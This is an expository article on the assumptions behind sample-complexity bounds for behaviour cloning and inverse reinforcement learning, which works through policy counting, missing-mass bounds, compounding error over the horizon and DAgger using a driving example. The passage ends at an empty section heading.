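# Assumptions behind sample-complexity guarantees for behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

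## Learning from demonstrations and what a sample-complexity guarantee says

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded examples of someone performing it. It suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to specify, such as driving, which most people can do even though almost nobody could write a formula that scores every second of it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a rule of behaviour by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, human or otherwise, whom it collectively calls the expert.

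Recording an expert takes time and money, so it matters how many recordings are enough. A sample-complexity guarantee is a theorem that gives a formula for this number. The formula holds only under certain assumptions, and the number it gives can be badly wrong when they fail.

### A learner that copies a driver

A driver keeps a car on a winding road, and a program, called the learner, has to do the same after training on recordings of the driver. The state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, which here means the car's position in its lane, its speed, and how sharp the next bend is. The action is what the driver does in that state, and for simplicity there are three: steer left, hold straight, or steer right. A policy is a rule that gives an action in every state. It is deterministic if it always gives the same action in the same state, and stochastic if it gives a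 probability for each action. The driver is called the expert, and the driver's habits are a policy.

The transition dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that turns a state and an action into the next state. Here they cover how the car responds to steering and how much grip the road offers. The horizon, H, is the number of decision steps in one run. A 100-second drive with one steering decision per second has H = 100. A trajectory, or demonstration, is the record of one complete run, here a sequence of 100 states and 100 actions, and n is the number of expert trajectories in the dataset.

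The reward is a number that attaches to each step and measures how well things are going, say 1 for every second the car stays in its lane and 0 otherwise. Adding up the steps gives the total reward of a run. The reward range, R, is the largest total that a run can earn. With a point available every second, R = H = 100, and theorists call this dense reward. If the only thing that counts is arriving, and arriving earns one point, R = 1. (States, actions, dynamics, reward and horizon together make up what the literature calls a Markov decision process.)

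The recordings contain states and actions but no rewards, yet the learner is evaluated by its reward. Because chance affects each drive, the comparison uses averages over many runs. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, the performance gap is J(expert) − J(learner). For example, if the expert driver averages 95 points and the learner averages 80, the gap is 15.

Theorems also differ in what they assume the learner can do. An offline learner has only the fixed recordings. An online learner can drive for itself and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study both, and a third setting where the learner has fixed recordings but also knows the dynamics exactly, as a robotics team with an accurate simulator might.

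### What behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning do

Behaviour cloning treats learning from demonstrations as supervised learning, which means predicting labels from examples. It breaks the trajectories into pairs of state and action, so 50 recorded drives give 5,000 pairs. The designer chooses a policy class, Π, which is the set of policies the learner can output. This could be every setting of the weights of a particular neural network. The designer also chooses a loss, which measures how far a policy's actions are from the recorded ones. The simplest loss counts disagreements. Another common one, the logarithmic loss, penalises a policy for giving low probability to what the driver did. The computer searches Π for the policy with the smallest loss on the recorded pairs and returns it. The procedure doesn't need a reward, a model of the car or any practice driving.

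Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to recover the driver's objective. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines its input as the demonstrated trajectories plus a decision process with the reward missing, and its output as a reward function that best explains the behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual loop. The algorithm starts with a family of possible rewards, for instance a weighted sum of features such as distance from the lane centre, speed and jerkiness of steering. It adjusts the weights so that the recorded drives receive a high reward, then finds a policy that maximises the adjusted reward, which requires knowing the dynamics or being able to try actions out. It compares this policy with the recorded drives, adjusts the weights again, and repeats the process until little changes. It then returns the reward and its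 corresponding policy.

The same textbook uses a driving example to show why someone might infer a reward first instead of copying the expert's actions directly. A robot has to cross a city quickly, and an expert gives it some sample routes. Behaviour cloning might learn "turn right at this junction", which is no help at a junction the expert never visited. IRL might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets nobody demonstrated. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make the point in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can in principle carry over to new dynamics, whereas a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it came from.

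However, many rewards explain the same driving. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any recording perfectly but is uninformative. IRL algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among rewards, and the example of the city works only if that rule happens to pick a reward based on speed limits rather than on some accidental feature of the sample routes.

### The form of a guarantee

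Nearly all the theorems about performance have the same shape. With n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ some expression in n, H, R, log|Π| and δ.

For a concrete case, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, copying a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to Π, has a performance gap of at most

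8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the drive has R = 100, the policy class holds a million policies, and δ = 0.05. The expression comes to about 14,000/n. To bring the guaranteed gap down to 10 points out of 100 takes 1,401 recorded drives. That count is the sample complexity for this target: the smallest n at which the bound meets it.

The number of demonstrations is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the bound. R sets the scale, since a gap of 10 points matters much less when a run can earn 100 points than when it can earn 12. H affects this formula only through R and, in some cases, through the size of Π. In other theorems H appears explicitly, sometimes squared.

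|Π| is the number of policies in the class, and a bigger class costs more data because more wrong policies can fit the recordings by luck. The logarithm makes this cost mild. Imagine that Π consists of every lookup table that assigns one of the three steering actions to each of 50 road situations. There are 3 to the power 50 such tables, roughly 7 × 10²³, but the logarithm of that number is only about 55, and the drives needed for a 10-point gap rise from 1,401 to 4,690. Neural networks have continuous weights and hence infinitely many policies. Foster and colleagues treat finite classes mainly to keep the presentation simple, and give versions for infinite classes separately.

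δ is the allowance for a bad batch of recordings. Which drives end up on file is partly luck, and an unlucky set might contain no sharp left bends at all. With δ = 0.05, at most one batch in twenty may break the bound. Extra confidence is cheap, since δ too sits inside a logarithm: cutting it to 0.005 raises the 1,401 drives to 1,585. It is easy to misread this probability as a statement about single trips, and it isn't one. The gap is an average over runs, and an average loss of 10 points is consistent with a car that loses a little on every trip and with a car that runs flawlessly nine times and leaves the road at the start of the tenth.

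A bound can also be true but uninformative. With 140 drives or fewer, the expression above exceeds 100, which is more than any learner could lose. Many papers also leave out constants such as the 8 and state only that the gap is at most proportional to some expression. Such results show how the need for data grows with H or R, but they don't give the number of drives needed. Rajaraman and colleagues state their main results this way. They also bound the average gap over possible batches, so no δ appears.

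The results so far are upper bounds. Each gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for one method on every problem that satisfies the premises. A lower bound applies to every method. It establishes that, for any learner, there is some problem on which that learner's gap stays above a stated size unless n is large enough. Rajaraman and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind and contrast them with an earlier example from Ross and Bagnell (2010). That example shows how much a learner with a certain error rate can lose, but it does not show that the loss is unavoidable, because ordinary behaviour cloning gets the example exactly right after one trajectory.

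When an upper and a lower bound match, no method can improve on that worst case under the same assumptions, but a gap between them leaves room for a better method or a better proof. For a deterministic expert and a learner that knows the dynamics, Rajaraman and colleagues had an upper bound that grows with H to the power 1.5 (once demonstrations are plentiful) and a lower bound that grows with H. On the 100-step drive, that leaves a gap of a factor of ten. Both bounds describe the worst problem in a class, so a particular road may need far fewer recordings than either bound.

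### Three quantities that a theorem may bound

Two papers can both report that a few hundred demonstrations are enough while bounding different quantities, so it helps to check the left-hand side of each inequality.

A sample-complexity guarantee may bound the imitation error, ε, which is the average per-step probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in states that arise when the expert is driving. How often each of those states comes up is called the expert's state distribution. Imitation error can be measured on a held-out test set of recordings, without the learner ever driving, and ordinary supervised-learning theory bounds it.

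The guarantee may instead bound the performance gap, which is the difference in total reward between the expert and the learner when each drives. The learner's small mistakes then affect which states it meets next. If it drifts towards the verge, it has to steer from a position the expert was never in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in execution, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the learner meets. Bounding the performance gap by the imitation error therefore takes a further argument. The classical one turns an imitation error of ε into a gap of up to order εH² over H steps under dense reward. Imitation error can also be large without any loss of reward. If the expert keeps to the left of the lane and the learner keeps to the right, they may disagree at many steps while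 both earn full reward.

Theorems about IRL can also bound the accuracy of the recovered reward. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies how accurately a learner can estimate the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. The learner gets its samples by querying the environment and the expert in any state it chooses, rather than from trajectories, so the paper's sample counts can't be compared directly with a number of recorded drives.

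A policy can drive well even if it was computed from the wrong reward. Suppose one candidate reward is for staying in the lane and another is for keeping a fixed distance from the white line. On the recorded road the two coincide, so a policy computed from either drives well. If the line is repainted in a different place, only one of the rewards is still right. Some IRL theorems nevertheless bound performance. Villin and colleagues estimate a reward, but they bound a version of the performance gap for the resulting policy, measured under the expert's true reward.

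### The demonstrator as the benchmark

All the behaviour-cloning results compare the learner with whoever made the recordings. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy and need not be optimal. If the driver averages 70 points out of 100 and the guaranteed gap is at most 10, the learner averages at least 60, but the guarantee does not cover the 30 points the driver was missing. A learner that copies a driver's habit of cutting corners has succeeded by this standard. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation learning does not in general aim to outperform the expert, though some methods try to refine or correct poor demonstrations.

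IRL is more demanding here because it infers what the expert is trying to achieve. If the driver cuts corners out of carelessness, an algorithm that treats every action as deliberate will infer a reward for cutting corners. Any IRL method must therefore make an assumption about how the expert's choices relate to reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms assume one of three things: that the expert is optimal, that the expert is noisily optimal and picks better actions more often, or that the expert earns reward while otherwise acting as randomly as possible.

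### The premises

The main premises are few enough to list.

| Premise | In the driving example | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Independent demonstrations from one expert | Separate drives by the same driver, none affecting another | Both methods |
| Known horizon | Every drive has the same known number of steps, here 100 | Both methods |
| Realizability | The policy class contains the driver's own policy | Behaviour cloning; for IRL, the reward family must contain the driver's reward |
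| Suitable measure of error | A small loss on the recordings implies that little reward is at stake | Both methods |
| Knowledge of the dynamics | The learner knows, or can find out, how the car responds | IRL |
| Model of how the expert chooses | For example, the driver always takes the best action | IRL |

These are standard working assumptions. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, use the independence premise for language models, with prompts in place of roads and written answers in place of drives. They define realizability exactly as in the table and call a setting misspecified when realizability fails. The effect of a failed premise varies a good deal from one premise to another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very mild error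 in the model of the expert's choices can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

Theorems about behaviour cloning also assume, usually without stating it, that the learner will act under the same dynamics as the expert did. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning When to Stop* and find that the classical guarantees become vacuous. They give the example of a car that has trained only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. If the new conditions lead to states that never occurred in training, even unlimited dry-road recordings can't determine what the expert would do there.

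## From the number of demonstrations to an error rate on the expert's states

Most bounds on the performance gap combine two steps. The first bounds the imitation error, ε, in terms of the number of demonstrations, n. The second bounds the lost reward in terms of ε, and it needs separate assumptions about how much reward a wrong action loses. Theorists derive the first step with ordinary statistics, by counting either the states that the demonstrations missed or the policies that the demonstrations failed to rule out.

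### Counting unseen states

If the driver is deterministic and the learner keeps a lookup table, one recording of the car drifting left before a gentle right-hand bend is enough for the learner to copy exactly what the driver does in that state. The learner can make mistakes only in states that no recording contains. Rajaraman and colleagues build their analysis of behaviour cloning on this observation. They use a separate table for each step of the run, because their expert may act differently in the same state at step 12 and at step 40. A state therefore counts as seen at step 40 only if some recording reached it at step 40.

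Fix one step, and let p be the probability that the driver is in a particular state at that step. One drive misses the state with probability 1 − p, and n independent drives all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. A missing state causes an error only when it comes up, which happens with probability p. Its expected contribution to the learner's error at that step is therefore at most

p(1 − p)^n.

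This product is small at both extremes. A common state comes up often, but the recordings almost certainly contain it. A very rare state is probably missing, but it hardly ever matters. To find the worst case in between, take the derivative, which is (1 − p)^(n−1) · (1 − (n + 1)p). It is zero at p = 1/(n + 1), where the product equals

(1/n) · (1 − 1/(n + 1))^(n+1).

The second factor is always below 1/e (about 0.368), because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). So each state contributes at most 1/(en), however common or rare it is. Summing over states gives an expected unseen probability of at most |S|/(en), where |S| is the number of states. The bound is the same at every step, so it also holds for the average over steps, which is the imitation error. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove the inequality for sampling in general. Rajaraman and colleagues use the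 slightly looser constant 4/9 in place of 1/e.

If the driver is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 states at a given step, the expected share of states unseen after 1,000 drives is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 36.8%, and the bound gives the same figure. After 5,000 drives, the expected share is 0.7%, while the bound is 7.4%.

The bound is ten times too high here because equally likely states are an easy case when there are more recordings than states. Berend and Kontorovich show that the worst case for large n has one very common state and many equally rare ones. If the car is on a plain straight road 80% of the time and the other 20% is divided equally among 999 unusual situations, the expected unseen share after 5,000 drives is 7.35%, just under the bound's 7.36%. Real driving looks more like this than like 1,000 equally likely states, so the bound is not obviously too pessimistic.

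A single rare state has little effect on the average error. Suppose a deer stands in the road at this step in one drive out of 10,000. A set of 1,000 drives has a 90% chance of containing no deer, and it takes about 30,000 drives to have a 95% chance of recording at least one. Yet the deer can never add more than 0.0001 to the imitation error. Rare states matter to the average only when there are many of them. If 1,000 different hazards are each as rare as the deer, together they make up 10% of what happens at this step, and about nine-tenths of that 10% is still unseen after 1,000 drives.

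All these figures are averages over the batches of recordings that the driver might have produced. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Rajaraman and colleagues add a term of 3√|S| · log(H/δ)/n. With 1,000 states, 5,000 drives, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, the total is 23%. A general inequality by McAllester and Ortiz (2003), quoted by Berend and Kontorovich, gives a lower figure of 11.4% for the same example when applied to each of the 100 steps. But its extra term shrinks only as 1/√n, so the formula from Rajaraman and colleagues gives the lower figure beyond about 77,000 drives.

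Nobody knows |S| for a real road, but the Good–Turing estimate doesn't need it. It estimates the unseen share at a given step by dividing the number of states that appeared exactly once at that step by n. If 600 of 5,000 drives were each in a state at step 40 that no other drive was in at that step, the unseen share there is about 12%. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

With infinitely many states, no bound of this kind exists. Berend and Kontorovich show that for any rate of decrease, some distribution has an unseen share that falls more slowly. If the recordings store the car's position to full precision, no state repeats, so every recorded state is a singleton and the unseen share stays at 100% for any n. A lookup table is then useless, and the learner has to generalise from recorded states to similar ones.

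### Counting policies

A policy class, Π, can build in that generalisation. One example is the class of rules of the form "steer right if the car is more than *a* centimetres left of centre, steer left if it is more than *b* centimetres right of centre, otherwise hold straight", where *a* and *b* can each take 1,000 values. This class has a million policies, and each one gives an action at every position, whether or not that position was recorded.

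If the driver follows one of these rules, at least one policy in the class agrees with every recording, and the learner picks any policy that does. A bad policy could also agree with every recording by luck, but the chance of this is easy to bound.

Take a policy whose imitation error is more than ε. The chance that it disagrees with the driver somewhere in a random drive is at least its average chance of disagreeing per step, so it is also more than ε. One drive therefore fails to expose the policy with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent drives all fail with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |Π| bad policies, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |Π| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

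ε = log(|Π|/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that agrees with all the recordings has an imitation error of at most this bound. With a million policies, 1,000 drives and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.7%. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound.

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound either, even though 1,000 drives of 100 steps contain 100,000 recorded actions. Foster and colleagues point out that the bound is tight up to constants even when Π holds only two policies, because steps within a drive depend on one another. Suppose two policies differ only in fog, and one drive in 100 is foggy throughout. A hundred drives contain 10,000 steps, but there is a 37% chance that none of the drives is foggy, in which case the learner can't use those steps to determine which policy is right.

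For lookup tables, counting policies gives a weaker result than counting states. There are 3^1,000 tables that assign one of three actions to each of 1,000 states at a given step, and the logarithm of that number is about 1,099. With 5,000 drives and δ = 0.05, counting policies gives an error bound of 22%, whereas counting states gave 7.4%. The bounds differ partly because the 22% holds for 95% of batches, while the 7.4% is an average over batches. The rest of the difference comes from the number of actions, which affects the policy count through log 3 but doesn't affect the state count.

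### Networks with a billion parameters

The policy-counting bound is still true for the models that people now train, but it is too loose to be useful. A network with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has 2 to the power 16 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. With a million demonstrations, the bound only guarantees an imitation error below 11,000, but the error can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% would take 110 billion drives, or about 350,000 years at 100 seconds each.

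The count |Π| treats every setting of the weights as a different policy, even though many settings give identical or nearly identical policies. Theorists therefore often replace |Π| with a covering number, the smallest number of representative policies such that every policy in the class is close to one of them. For ten weights between −1 and 1, spacing the representatives 0.02 apart gives roughly 100^10 representatives. The natural logarithm of that number is about 46, even though the class is infinite. Foster and colleagues find that for policies built from a weighted sum of d features, d replaces log|Π|, up to logarithmic factors. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) applies the same idea to policies that turn estimated action values into probabilities. Close values give close probabilities, so a set of representative value functions also gives a set of representative policies.

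*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyses adversarial imitation learning, in which one algorithm adjusts the policy while another searches for a reward that separates the policy from the expert. The number of expert trajectories this method needs grows with the logarithm of the covering number of the reward class, rather than that of the policy class. The complexity of the learner's value functions instead affects how much interaction with the environment it needs.

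Covering alone doesn't give a useful guarantee for the billion-parameter network, since 100 representatives per weight still gives a logarithm of 4.6 × 10⁹. Norm-based measures depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Each layer of a network can stretch differences between its inputs only so far, and the product of the layers' norms limits how far the whole network can stretch them. A network with small norms therefore can't respond sharply to small changes in its input, however many weights it has. In experiments in 2024, Foster and colleagues used the logarithm of this product as a rough proxy for complexity. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, both the proxy and the learner's performance gap rose as the sequences got longer. Both rose much less in a car-racing task. This suggests that complexity is linked to the performance gap, but they did not compute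 a guarantee from the proxy.

Compression has been the most successful replacement for parameter counting so far. If the coding scheme is fixed before anyone looks at the data, at most 2 to the power C models have a code of exactly C bits, so C · log 2 (plus a small correction) can replace log|Π| for a trained model that compresses to C bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) applied this to language models. Training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human text is behaviour cloning with the writers as the expert. The bounds were informative only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2, a small model by later standards, and those versions wrote ungrammatical text.

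*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) then counted tokens instead of whole documents as data points, which gave far more data relative to the model's size. It obtained informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. At two bits each, that model's 70 billion parameters take up 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, and one of the paper's datasets held 1.2 × 10¹² tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derived bounds that get stronger as models grow, provided the training data grows in proportion.

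Those results depend on an enormous amount of text, and demonstrations of driving or robot tasks are much scarcer. With 5,000 demonstrations, the formula log(|Π|/δ)/n guarantees an error of 10% only if each policy in the class can be specified in about 717 bits, or 90 bytes, which is about the size of one short sentence of plain text. Large networks may well learn from 5,000 demonstrations in practice, but a bound based on counting policies doesn't explain why.

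### Experts who vary their actions

When the expert is stochastic, seeing a state once is no longer enough to know what the expert does there. Suppose the driver passes a traffic island on the left or the right with equal probability. Even a perfect copy of this driver would disagree with the original on half of all visits, so counting disagreements no longer measures how well the learner imitates the expert. Theorists instead compare the probabilities of actions, using the total variation distance. With two actions, this is the difference between the driver's probability of going left and the learner's.

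Estimates of these probabilities improve slowly with more data. After 100 visits to the island, the observed share of lefts is typically about 4 percentage points away from the true 50%. After 10,000 visits, the gap is about 0.4 points, so a hundred times more data makes the error only ten times smaller. For a deterministic expert, the same increase makes the bound on the unseen share a hundred times smaller. The error also grows with the number of actions. Rajaraman and colleagues note that with |A| actions, it is of order √(|A|/n) even in a problem with a single state.

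The MIMIC-EMP algorithm avoids this problem. If the recordings contain the current state at the current step, it chooses each action as often as the expert did there. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss does the same when the learner has a lookup table. The proof compares the rewards of three policies without showing that the learner's probabilities are accurate.

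1. Consider a simpler policy that, in each recorded state, copies whichever action the first recording took there. Averaged over batches, it earns exactly as much as MIMIC-EMP. The recorded actions in a state are independent draws from the expert's probabilities, so choosing one at random is no different on average from choosing the first.
2. Imagine that the expert's random choices sit in lists written in advance, one list for each state and step, and that the expert uses the next entry on each visit. A hypothetical policy always plays the first entry. On average it earns as much as the expert, because a run meets each combination of state and step at most once and the first entry is a fair draw.
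3. The hypothetical policy and the simpler policy take the same action in every recorded state. Their rewards can therefore differ only in runs that reach an unrecorded state.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that the chance of reaching such a state during a run is at most |S|H · log(n)/n. A run can lose at most H points under dense reward, so the average performance gap is at most |S|H² · log(n)/n. This bound no longer depends on the number of actions, and it again scales as 1/n, apart from the logarithm.

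The logarithm increases the number of drives required. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, it takes about 17 million drives to reduce the chance of reaching an unrecorded state to 10%. For a deterministic driver, summing the earlier bound over the 100 steps gives about 370,000.

A more serious limitation is that the result holds only on average over batches. Suppose that passing the island on the left earns a point and passing on the right earns nothing, so the driver averages 0.5. A learner whose 100 recordings include 55 lefts will average 0.55. The gap averages out to zero over batches, but a team has only one batch, and its learner will usually be a few hundredths above or below the driver. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general, because for any learner there is a problem with three states, two actions and two candidate policies where the gap is at least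 of order 1/√n with probability at least 1/8.

They also extend the policy count to stochastic experts. For a finite class that contains the expert, behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss satisfies

(Hellinger distance)² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The Hellinger distance here compares the learner's whole trajectories with the expert's. To compute its square, take the square root of each trajectory's probability under the two policies, square the difference, and add up over all trajectories. The 1/n looks like a return to the fast rate, but it applies to a squared quantity. For a single choice at the island, probabilities of 50% and 55% have a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.0025, which is roughly the square of the 5-point difference. Halving the difference in probabilities still takes four times as much data.

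### An average over the expert's own states

All these error rates are averages over the expert's state distribution. States that the expert never enters have zero weight, so a learner's actions there don't affect its imitation error. The language-model results have the same restriction. Lotfi and colleagues explain that their token-level bound covers new continuations of passages from the training text, but not passages that differ from it.

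The weighting also matters for states that the expert rarely enters. Suppose that the learner always steers the wrong way when a wheel is over the white line and steers correctly otherwise. The driver puts a wheel over the line in one step out of 1,000, so the learner's imitation error is 0.1%. If the learner's own steering puts a wheel over the line in one step out of 20, it will make mistakes in 5% of steps, fifty times its imitation error. How much reward it loses depends on what happens after each mistake.

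## Compounding error and the quadratic dependence on the horizon

One wrong action can take a learner into states where it makes more mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that mistakes can compound this way and derives an upper bound on the lost reward that grows with the square of the horizon.

### From the first mistake to the lost reward

The derivation assumes the worst case after the learner's first mistake, in which the rest of the run earns nothing. Suppose the driver is deterministic and the reward is dense, with each of the H steps worth up to one point. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner would disagree with the driver in the states the driver reaches at step t. The imitation error ε is the average of ε_1 to ε_H, so they sum to εH.

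Now imagine the driver and the learner in two identical cars that start in the same place and meet the same gusts of wind and patches of ice. Until the learner first disagrees, both cars pass through exactly the same states. The first disagreement can come at step t only if the driver's own run reaches a state there in which the learner would act differently, and this happens with probability at most ε_t. At that point H − t + 1 steps remain, counting step t itself, so the learner can lose at most H − t + 1 points. Summing over every step at which the first mistake could come gives

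J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ Σ ε_t · (H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σ ε_t = εH².

No run can lose more than H points, so the gap is at most min(H, εH²). The H² term arises because the first mistake can happen at any of the H steps and can then affect up to H steps.

The argument works even if mistakes at different steps depend on one another. Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same inequality for a stochastic driver, with the total variation distance in place of the chance of disagreement. If the total reward has range R, a run that contains a mistake loses at most R, so the bound is εHR. If the only reward is one point for arriving, R is 1 and the bound grows linearly with H.

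### A car that cannot get back on the road

Suppose the learner has a 0.1% chance of slipping off the road at each step, a slip is permanent, and the learner loses one point for every step off the road. The driver never slips. The chance that the learner's car has left the road by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, which is also its expected loss at step t. The expected total loss is the sum of these losses over the run. Suppose instead that the learner loses one point for a slip and the car is back on the road at the next step.

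| With ε = 0.001 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one slip | 9.5% | 63% |
| Expected loss if a slip is permanent | 4.9 | 368 |
| Expected loss if the car recovers after one step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bound, min(H, εH²) | 10 | 1,000 |

A drive ten times as long loses 75 times as many points when slips are permanent, but only ten times as many when the car recovers. With permanent slips, the loss on the short drive is close to εH²/2, because a slip comes halfway through on average and loses the points for the second half. On the long drive, the car has more often than not left the road before the end, so the loss grows more slowly than H² and levels off towards H.

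The bound for the short drive is about twice the actual loss because this learner's mistakes are spread evenly over the run. A learner with a 10% chance of slipping at the first step of a 100-step drive, and no chance of slipping later, still has an imitation error of 0.1%, but it loses 10 points on average, which is exactly the bound. If the 10% chance comes at the last step instead, the average loss is 0.1 points. All these learners have the same imitation error, so a team that tests on held-out recordings learns more from plotting the error at each step than from the average.

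### Recoverability

Whether a slip is permanent depends partly on the road and partly on who is steering afterwards. Recoverability, μ, measures only what the expert could do. Let Q_h(x, a) be the expected reward from step h onwards if the car takes action a in state x and the driver controls every later step. Then μ is the largest value of

Q_h(x, driver's action) − Q_h(x, a)

over all states, actions and steps, or zero if no action is worse than the driver's. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the driver takes over immediately, and it lies between 0 and R. In the example with permanent slips, a slip at the first step costs the whole run, so μ = H. If the driver can always be back on the road at the next step, μ = 1.

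The idea comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They take the maximum only over states the learner can reach, whereas Foster and colleagues take it over all states. Under the wider definition, a single cliff edge makes μ large even if no learner would drive near it. Ross and colleagues note that μ stays bounded as H grows if, after a mistake, the expert can return within a few steps to roughly the states it would otherwise have been in.

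A small μ limits the performance gap only in combination with a different error rate, ε′, which is the average per-step probability that the learner disagrees with the driver in the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the gap is at most μHε′ by comparing a series of mixed runs in which the learner drives the first k steps and the driver finishes. The driver takes every step when k = 0, and the learner does when k = H. Raising k by one gives the learner one more action, in a state reached by its own driving, and the driver still completes the run. Performance stays the same if the two agree in that state and falls by at most μ if they don't. Adding up the H changes gives the bound.

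The difference between ε and ε′ explains why behaviour cloning can suffer compounding error even on a road where recovery is easy. Suppose the driver could always steer back in one step, but the recordings contain no car off the road, and the learner holds straight there. Then μ = 1, but the learner never returns to the road after a slip. Its error rate is 0.1% on the driver's states, but on its own states it is 4.9% over a 100-step drive and 36.8% over a 1,000-step drive, because it is wrong at every step it spends off the road. Multiplying these last two rates by μH gives losses of 4.9 and 368 points, the same as on the road where nobody could recover.

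### DAgger

The bound μHε′ suggests training the learner on the states that it reaches itself. Nobody can collect those states in advance, because they depend on the policy that the training produces. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which alternates between driving and training:

1. Record some drives by the expert and train a policy on them.
2. Let this policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
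3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep the policy that does best on validation data.

If an early policy puts two wheels on the verge, the next training set includes that state, along with the steering action that brings the car back. Early policies can also be so bad that they reach states no competent policy would reach. The algorithm can therefore let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, although Ross and colleagues found that handing control to the learner straight after the first round often worked best.

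Each new policy reaches different states, so it isn't obvious that the process converges. The proof treats the rounds as a repeated game in which the algorithm chooses a policy and then receives that policy's error rate on the states it reached. DAgger always chooses the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. For suitable loss functions, the average error of these policies approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, measured on the pooled states from every round. At least one of the chosen policies must do as well as this average on its own states. Ross and colleagues conclude that, after enough rounds, some policy in the sequence has a gap of at most μH times the error of the best policy in hindsight, plus a constant. The guarantee doesn't necessarily apply to the last policy, which is why step 5 selects one from the sequence.

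For a deterministic expert who belongs to the policy class, Foster and colleagues give the bound in terms of the number of runs, n, that the expert has annotated. The gap is at most of order

μH · log|Π| / n.

The classical analysis of behaviour cloning multiplies an imitation error of order log|Π|/n by RH, while DAgger's bound replaces R with μ. On a 100-step drive with dense reward, DAgger's bound requires 1/100 as many runs if μ = 1. If mistakes can't be corrected, μ = H and the two bounds are the same.

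In the original experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. That paper also discusses a common alternative, in which a robot carries out several actions each time it queries its policy. With ten actions per query, the robot makes only ten decisions in a 100-step task, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake, but it can't react to anything that happens between them.

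DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, and labelling every state of every run is a lot of work. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a variant that asks about one randomly chosen state per run. For a deterministic expert in Π, its gap is at most

μH · (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of labelled states. With a million policies, δ = 0.05, H = 100 and μ = 1, a guaranteed gap of 10 points takes 199 labels. The logarithmic-loss guarantee for behaviour cloning needed 1,401 complete drives for the same target, which contain 140,100 recorded actions. Most of this saving is in labels rather than drives. The variant still needs 199 drives to collect its 199 labels, and the remaining sevenfold difference in drives comes from the constants in the two proofs.

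Asking the expert for an answer may well cost more than recording an action while the expert drives normally. Li and Zhang find that their variant has the better guarantee as long as the ratio of these costs is well below R/μ, which is 100 in the example. They also tested it on four simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps each. On several tasks it matched or beat behaviour cloning while using half as many labels, although the advantage was smaller on the easier ones.

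### Whether the quadratic belongs to the method or the problem

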